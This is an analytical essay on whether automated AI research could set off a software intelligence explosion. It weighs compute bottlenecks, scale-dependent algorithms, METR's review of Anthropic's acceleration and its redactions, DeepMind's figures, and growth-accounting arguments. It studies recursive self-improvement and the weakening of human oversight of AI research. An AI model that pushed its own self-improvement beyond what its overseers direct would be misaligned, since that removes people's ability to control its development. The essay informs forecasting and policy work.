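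The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list a very different estimate for the same company and year, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant throughout, but changes in the true ratio could badly distort the result.

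Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. That is fair for the near-frontier version, where the estimate stays around zero or below, but the main estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, with a margin of error that easily includes the threshold of one, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently.

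Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on compute as "mixed" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They write that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that it is unclear whether they must. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research.

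Until then, forecasters have to choose an assumption. In Forethought's simulation, extra thought can substitute for experiments, whereas *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) initially treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. In that initial model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI time horizons. With human researchers added to the model, the reduction is still about 45%.

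### Cheaper and smaller experiments

The ceilings in the table are based on a fixed number of experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. If running a model also takes half the compute, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers too. Both inputs then double, so research output doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1.

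A more efficient training method lets a developer run more experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. This helps only if experiments on models of that capability remain useful. The developer's best model will have improved too, because the method makes experiments and frontier training more efficient by the same factor. The developer can therefore run only the same number of near-frontier experiments as before.

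Davidson answers that researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller trials. He also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The supply therefore allowed fewer and fewer experiments near that scale, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because research staffs were growing quickly and could have partly made up for the reduced number of experiments.

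Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, replied in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that "small" experiments have become much bigger. He notes that a trial on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips is small next to a full training run but uses vast computing power by the standards of a few years earlier. So the decade shows only that researchers can extrapolate from trials below the frontier while those trials are growing. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to extrapolate without that growth.

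Automated researchers could also think harder about each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much progress an AI system makes with a given amount of experimental compute when it chooses and interprets the experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 used the compute more efficiently when it reasoned more. Adding a more elaborate setup to the highest reasoning setting made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as that setting alone, at 53% more total cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this gain may not be real. More reasoning can evidently replace some experiments, but the results cover a modest range of effort, and reasoning also uses computing power.

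### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Some improvements, which researchers call scale-dependent, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. These improvements create a further problem for research done with a fixed supply of chips.

The best-known example is the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Researchers at MIT FutureTech trained both at several sizes, and Anson Ho summarises their results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). In a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer matched the LSTM's performance with about a sixth of the compute. In a run thirty times larger, it needed a twenty-sixth. The MIT group's paper, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes 91% of efficiency gains, projected to the largest runs of 2025, to two changes whose benefits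 depend on scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

On the group's figures, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this with the gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, which would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Roughly half the apparent pace of research therefore came from using the same few ideas in larger runs. Estimates of r that rest on that pace would also fall by about half. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the highest central estimate in the previous section, would drop from 1.89 to about 0.95.

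But the MIT experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the group extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. The group did not test improvements in data or in training after the main run. Ho observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. An automated researcher might make a good deal of progress by improving data, even with a fixed supply of chips.

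Small-scale tests can also miss good ideas. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory introduced in 2019, looked unimportant because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became valuable when models grew. Josephson and his colleagues tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain in efficiency, whereas the largest scale-dependent advances have given 10- to 50-fold gains or more. Small tests can also overrate ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

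Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. His argument is about how AI companies probably measure their own progress. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025, and another with 3 × 10^25 operations and newer algorithms in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

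The correction is modest because training runs grew only threefold between the two measurements. It would be much larger for an algorithm that researchers discovered early and evaluated only after compute had grown a thousandfold. Davidson made up these numbers to illustrate the method, and he asks companies to publish real ones. Even so, a fall from 3.3 to 2.5 would reduce r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. Many estimates of r are close to one, so a correction of this size can determine whether r is above or below one. Public estimates also tend to rely on comparisons over many years, where the distortion is probably closer to the MIT group's figure of a half than to Davidson's quarter.

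Several estimates of r may instead be too low, because they assume that software efficiency triples each year. Ho now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold, which would roughly double those estimates. Forethought's notes add that each increase in scale may make new kinds of improvement discoverable. Many more good ideas might therefore be available in an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 operations than in one that began at 10^27.

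Ho leans towards thinking compute bottlenecks are strong and Davidson towards thinking they are weak, but their forecasts overlap. Both estimated the chance that automated research could improve software 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho put it at something like 15%, and Davidson, in 2025, at 10% to 40%.

### Nathan Lambert's case against a fast take-off

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, draws on the daily work of building models to argue that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development. But he thinks explosive progress requires each round of improvement to produce a bigger one without losing efficiency, and he expects the losses to grow as companies add compute and agents.

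Some of the gain from automation is lost because AI can automate only narrow work. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

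Another limit comes from running many agents at once. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can handle thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computer design, the part of a job that can't be divided among workers limits how fast the whole job can go. For example, if a four-month research cycle includes a three-month training run, unlimited researchers can shorten it only to three months. Amdahl's law is the CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5.

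Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can take three months or more. They mention ways around this delay, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training run or shortening runs through more efficient training, but they don't know how much these can help.

The last obstacle Lambert describes is organisational. Many of the improvements that AI makes today cost less than $1 million a day in computing. He doubts that companies will let AI systems run experiments from start to finish on billions of dollars' worth of chips, because he expects managers to keep deciding which projects get the chips.

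Lambert does not estimate the size of these losses, and a loop with losses can still accelerate if enough is left after each round. Some of the losses also depend on people remaining in charge. If AI systems could assign the tasks, it would no longer matter that a researcher cannot think of 300 of them, although Lambert expects the AI systems to have the same problem. Duplicated work is harder to avoid. The models in the previous section account for it, but they use data from periods when research inputs grew fairly steadily. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that limits on dividing up research may matter much more once automation makes those inputs grow extremely fast.

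## What AI companies' records show about research speed in 2026

The models in the last two sections need figures that AI companies rarely publish, such as how much faster researchers work with AI and how many chips their experiments use. Toner and colleagues found that evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, which measures models' time horizons, look through its internal data. Google DeepMind had assessed its own progress a few weeks earlier and reached a different result.

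### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. A team equivalent to two or three full-time staff spent mid-August to late October at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

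METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

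The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

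METR did not try the unreleased models itself, but it had their benchmark scores and recorded when each became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise grown at the old pace. Mythos seemed to belong to a new and larger class of model, so unusually heavy training might have produced a gain that later models would not repeat. Two findings answer most of this objection. The newer internal models continued the faster trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR is also confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change.

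When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Some sceptics suspect the opposite, that Anthropic optimises for the benchmarks it uses internally and so scores better on its own index than on Epoch AI's independent one. METR's published evidence does not settle this. METR also warns that Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive, and that models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

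Progress had sped up outside Anthropic too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration alone is therefore not evidence of the research loop, because a single good idea from human researchers can also speed up progress.

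### What Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which Tadepalli, Davidson and others have had to guess.

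Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as adding that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. It said that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. These facts leave the public relying on one organisation's judgement, though none of them suggests that METR inflated the result. A wish to keep access would more likely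 make an evaluator lenient towards the company it is evaluating.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public version was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two.

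Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that the company meets when overall progress runs, or is expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes an early November securities filing in which Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, judged from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it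 had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because each took a day or more to code, and that staff now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

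In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR may have seen none because Anthropic can keep giving its researchers more chips.

That possibility is behind the most substantial challenge to the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at experimental compute. If AI lets each researcher prepare more experiments, a company has a strong incentive to provide the chips to run them, and then some of the credit belongs to the chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

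software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive, and Anthropic also raises its research compute 2.5-fold. Software progress then runs 2.5 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have sped it up about 1.66-fold, and the extra compute alone about 1.51-fold, so 55% of the speedup can be attributed to labour. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

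Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and no published record confirms it. Chips also become more expensive to add when they have to come from training runs or paying customers, so a company will add fewer. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional research compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That increase is steep but perhaps not impossible for a company short of chips.

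The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase. But a competitor with the same AI and no extra chips would get only the smaller part of it. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is therefore more useful for judging who gains an advantage.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

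If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of several inputs. Cotra estimates the size of that speedup.

Cotra first separates software from chips. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been doubling once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. For effective compute to double four times a year while training compute still doubles once, efficiency must double three times. Software progress therefore has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If software had instead supplied two thirds of past growth, it would need to be 2.5 times as fast. She thinks a factor of 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures for the speed-up and for AI's share of it are both uncertain.

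To convert software progress into a number of researchers, she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula, which is the CES formula from the previous section with an elasticity of one. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour. If experimental compute has grown no faster than before, doubling software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

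Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the speed-up of researchers must be above the initial four to nine times, and she settles on about ten, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

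Cotra asks readers to picture the tenfold speedup as a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and who does everything, including reading and talking, ten times as fast. This is different from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

The squaring step matters most. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, software progress at 2 to 3 times the old rate requires a labour speed-up of about 3.5 to 7.4 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett used, the required speed-up is about 5 to 26 times. If Anthropic increased its experimental compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, 2 to 3 times would be enough. Ten times is a sensible middle estimate, but METR's data would fit a much smaller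 one.

Other forecasters have also converted labour speed-ups into overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that overall progress would double if labour sped up about fivefold. He thinks the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require a speed-up of around eightfold. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take an improvement about ten times as large as the one it was seeing, which Greenblatt interprets as a roughly fortyfold speed-up of labour. If METR is right that progress has doubled mostly because of AI, Anthropic's estimate was almost certainly too high, since even its own staff don't think they work forty times as fast.

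Staff think they work about twelve times as fast with the company's most capable internal model. This figure is the average from informal polls in October, in which employees voted with emoji on the company's Slack. Cotra notes that it is surprisingly close to her figure of ten, but the agreement is weak support because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already given little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things accurately.

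In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, AI made software developers take 19% longer to complete tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but it could not measure the speedup. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. METR's difficulty repeating the experiment is more relevant, because Anthropic's researchers work much as those developers did, with several agents at once.

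The amount of code merged provides a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies several standard economic models to this increase, and all of them imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI doesn't write longer code for the same job. If it does, the true gain is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

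### What the doubling implies about chips and the research loop

METR's result counts against the strongest version of the previous section's view that a shortage of experiments stops extra research labour from achieving much. With an elasticity of 0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would raise research output only 1.6-fold, so extra labour could not have produced the 2- to 3-fold increase in software progress in Cotra's calculation. Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that labour has sped up and compute growth has not, yet progress has roughly doubled.

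Davidson's argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because growth in the compute available for experiments would then have sped up too. METR's assurance covers training compute. Davidson thinks a shortage of experiments could still slow progress later. He also points out that Anthropic's training runs were still getting bigger. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen to improvements that work best at large scale if a developer had to stop adding chips.

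Davidson also distinguishes how soon AI will take over all of AI research from whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, two questions that many readers of METR's assessment conflated. He now expects the takeover much sooner than he did, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. His view on continued acceleration has changed less. He thinks a modest rise in capability has recently brought a large rise in research labour, which strengthens the feedback loop. He also takes the gains from reinforcement learning as a sign that research effort yields slightly more progress than he had thought. But a shortage of experiments could still hold back progress, so he thinks the question "still could go either way".

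In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, self-sustaining acceleration would have required research productivity to rise about tenfold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cotra's tenfold figure is not directly comparable, because it covers labour alone and describes later, stronger models, for which the threshold would be higher. Her argument also implies that the doubled pace would slow again if the help from AI stopped growing.

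The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Code written by AI and research led by AI

Companies publish figures for AI's share of the work far more often than for the pace of progress. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, people have more to review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the constraint. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to training runs.

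Google DeepMind is the clearest case of AI writing most of a company's production code without significantly speeding up its AI progress. DeepMind reported this in October 2026, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

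Part of the disagreement with METR's finding may come from the measurements. DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices and starting dates, and DeepMind assessed itself. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with some companies having accelerated and others not. The two companies may also differ in how much their research has accelerated. If so, the gain from capable coding agents depends on how a company organises its research around them and whether it has chips for the additional experiments.

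DeepMind's account soon changed. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer work than the October figures covered. AI could also have been a major factor even if progress was no faster than before, by making up for improvements getting harder to find. His remark included no number, so the October index remains the better evidence of DeepMind's pace.

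Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. By the company's measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, much lower than the 80% figure for code. This suggests that Claude writes a great deal of code for projects that people still direct.

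The figure is useful mainly as the first point in a series. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to delegate than the work Claude already leads. Companies tend to delegate the easiest projects first, so the trend could flatten well before full automation.

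OpenAI reported that its coding agents' share of research compute rose a hundredfold. That figure measures compute use and doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models improved as a result.

### Judgement in open-ended research

METR's index covers tasks with gradable answers, but much of a research scientist's work doesn't have them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a doubling on the AECI could come with a much smaller gain in the hardest parts of research. METR agrees that the link between its figures and broader ability is uncertain.

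The TasteVal experiment, discussed in the previous section, tests this more directly than anything else published in 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended AI research tasks for AI systems and human experts. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so no participant could gain an advantage from better coding. They recruited 24 experts and took the best expert attempt at each task.

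Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result suggests that AI supplies some of the judgement in research as well as faster typing. It also bears on the shortage of experiments, since a researcher who needs fewer than half the trials to make the same progress in effect has more than twice the chips.

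It answers the objection only in part. The tasks left the method open, but Jaffe and Sherburn still needed a way to score progress, and a company choosing a direction for next year's model has no such score. Eight tasks is also a small number. A recruited expert who is new to a problem may do worse than someone who has worked on it for years, and AI would have to replace the more experienced person at a frontier developer.

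METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers at the company described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon. This evidence suggests that the 2026 speed-up came mostly from people trying more ideas with AI's help, and that people still chose most of the ideas.

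## The argument that most of AI's value comes from ordinary work

METR's evidence from Anthropic is about how fast AI can improve AI. It doesn't show how much of AI's total value will come from research and how much from other work. Erdil and Barnett tried to estimate this in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, using growth accounting, a method that divides a country's economic growth among its causes. Their figures cover all research and development, from medicines to car engines, so AI research is only a small part of what they measured.

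Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that only automated R&D would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they dispute that R&D would be the most valuable use of a technology that could also do other work.

### The sources of American growth

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.9% a year in the US from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of that growth to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more or better equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew about 0.8% a year. R&D is only one of the things that raise TFP.

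For private R&D, they use a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate of about 0.2 percentage points a year. For public R&D, they rely on the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, who in 2023 credited it with about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about 50% |
| Private R&D | about 0.2 | about 10% |
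| Public R&D | about 0.2 | about 10% |
| Everything else | about 0.55 | about 30% |

Research therefore explains about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. "Everything else" includes better management, skills learned on the job and the spread of known techniques between firms.

As a check, Erdil and Barnett compare these contributions with spending. The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private R&D. This five-to-one ratio matches the ratio of the two contributions to growth. The check assumes that both kinds of spending run into diminishing returns equally fast.

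Erdil and Barnett use elasticities to estimate what automating ordinary work would be worth, because historical shares come from economies that had no automated workers of this kind. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They think this is probably about five times the elasticity for R&D, which would then be about 0.12. With these elasticities, doubling all labour while capital stays fixed would raise output by 52%, and doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%.

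Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that the way to create the most economic value is to automate whatever the economy currently pays most for. A month later, they founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and used the same reasoning to describe the company's market. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts total wages at around $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide.

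The first increase in output would lead to further increases. A much larger economy could invest more in equipment and would build up more practical experience, which would raise productivity even without formal research. Erdil and Barnett think this could push growth to at least ten times today's rate.

### Who would pay for automated research

Their second point is that inventors keep only part of what an invention is worth, which limits what companies would pay for AI research. Competitors copy the invention, patents expire and customers get much of the benefit through lower prices. If a new drug is worth $10 billion to patients but would earn its maker $1 billion, the maker won't pay more than $1 billion for AI researchers' work on it, however useful that work is. An insurer that spends $10 million on processing claims would pay almost that much for an agent that does the same job, if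 it had no cheaper alternative.

Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue from tasks unrelated to R&D. They advise developers to work on agents that can browse the internet, operate commercial software and do standard office jobs. They think this will be more profitable for the foreseeable future than building models that reason like Nobel laureates but only help researchers in fields such as biology.

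They don't estimate what share of an invention's value its owner keeps, so the size of this effect is unclear. The effect also matters less for training methods that a developer keeps secret.

Sellers of AI may not capture the value of ordinary work either. The $18 trillion is what employers pay for human labour, which is scarce. If several developers sell agents that do a job equally well, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running them, and the savings will go to employers and their customers. The wage bill is therefore a better measure of how much work there is to automate than of how much a seller would earn.

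The point about uncaptured value is also a problem for Erdil and Barnett's first argument. If companies keep only a small part of the benefit of their research, they will spend less on it than it is worth to society. Spending is then a poor guide to the value of research, which weakens the advice to automate whatever the economy pays most for. The match between spending and growth is also puzzling, because if research has large benefits for outsiders, a dollar of it should add more to growth than a dollar of capital investment, but on these figures the two add about the same.

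### A few AI workers or billions

The comparison of elasticities assumes that AI increases all labour and research labour by the same percentage. But research labour is about a twentieth of the total, so increasing it by 1% takes about a twentieth as many workers as increasing all labour by 1%. By Erdil and Barnett's own figures, those workers add a fifth as much to output. An extra worker in research therefore adds about four times as much as an extra worker elsewhere, once the research has had its effect on output.

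So the best use of AI workers depends on how many there are. The table below shows output, as a multiple of its current level, if all AI workers do ordinary work and if they all do research. It assumes that an AI worker is as productive as a human one and that capital stays fixed. The last column uses a higher elasticity for R&D, 0.3, which Erdil and Barnett derive from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

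| AI workforce compared with the human one | All in ordinary work | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% as large | 1.006 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10% as large | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Equally large | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 times as large | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

At an elasticity of 0.12, research is the better use of AI workers until they number about three quarters of the human workforce. At 0.3, it remains better until there are about 18 AI workers for every human worker. These thresholds assume that every AI worker does the same kind of job, which wouldn't happen in practice, but they show how much Erdil and Barnett's conclusion depends on AI labour being plentiful.

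The table is too favourable to research for several reasons. Research can take years or decades to raise output, while a processed claim is useful at once. The elasticity for R&D also covers laboratories and equipment, so adding only researchers would achieve less. If researchers account for two thirds of it, the gain in the first row falls from about 2% to 1.5%, which is still more than the 0.6% from ordinary work. The lower rows also assume that the elasticity stays the same when research labour grows 20-fold or 200-fold, which no economy has tried.

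The value that research creates but laboratories don't capture matters most while AI workers are scarce. Society would then gain more from putting them into research, but a private buyer who wants them for ordinary work might still outbid the laboratories, because the buyer keeps a larger share of the benefit. Once AI workers are plentiful enough, ordinary work is also worth more to society, provided that the elasticity for R&D is as low as 0.12.

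### How much past growth to credit to research

Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the data might understate research's contribution, either because so many of its benefits go to outsiders or because researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. But they don't think accounting for this could make R&D responsible for most TFP growth, because too many of the large productivity differences between countries and periods seem to have other causes.

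The argument is persuasive about differences between countries but less so about growth at the frontier. People in poor countries can read the same scientific journals as people in rich ones, so journals can't explain the gap between those countries. At the frontier, though, Erdil and Barnett count the spread of techniques between firms separately from research, even though somebody had to invent each technique before it could spread. Discoveries made abroad also raise American productivity, and an account based on American research spending probably counts those gains under "everything else" rather than research.

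The government funds about a quarter of US research, yet on these estimates public and private R&D contribute equally to productivity growth, so each public dollar adds about three times as much as each private one. If private research were as productive per dollar as public research, R&D would account for the whole 0.8 points of TFP growth. Private research is probably less productive, since companies keep many of their results to themselves and spend heavily on improving their own products. Still, an error in estimating how far private discoveries spread could greatly change research's estimated share of growth.

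Capital deepening also depends partly on new technology. A firm with plenty of typewriters has little reason to buy more, but the invention of the computer gives it a reason to invest again. In the standard model of long-run growth, a lasting rise in TFP leads firms to add capital until output per worker has risen by about 1.7 times as much (1 divided by labour's elasticity of 0.6). Including this added capital raises research's contribution from 0.4 points to almost 0.7, or from about a fifth of labour productivity growth to about a third. If research caused all TFP growth, its share would be about 70%.

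Bloom and colleagues attribute all TFP growth to research. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported but use it as a test. It gives R&D an elasticity of about 0.3, similar to capital's and half of labour's. Ordinary labour still ranks above R&D if AI increases ordinary and research labour by the same percentage, but the ranking is reversed in every row of the table, even the one with ten AI workers for every human.

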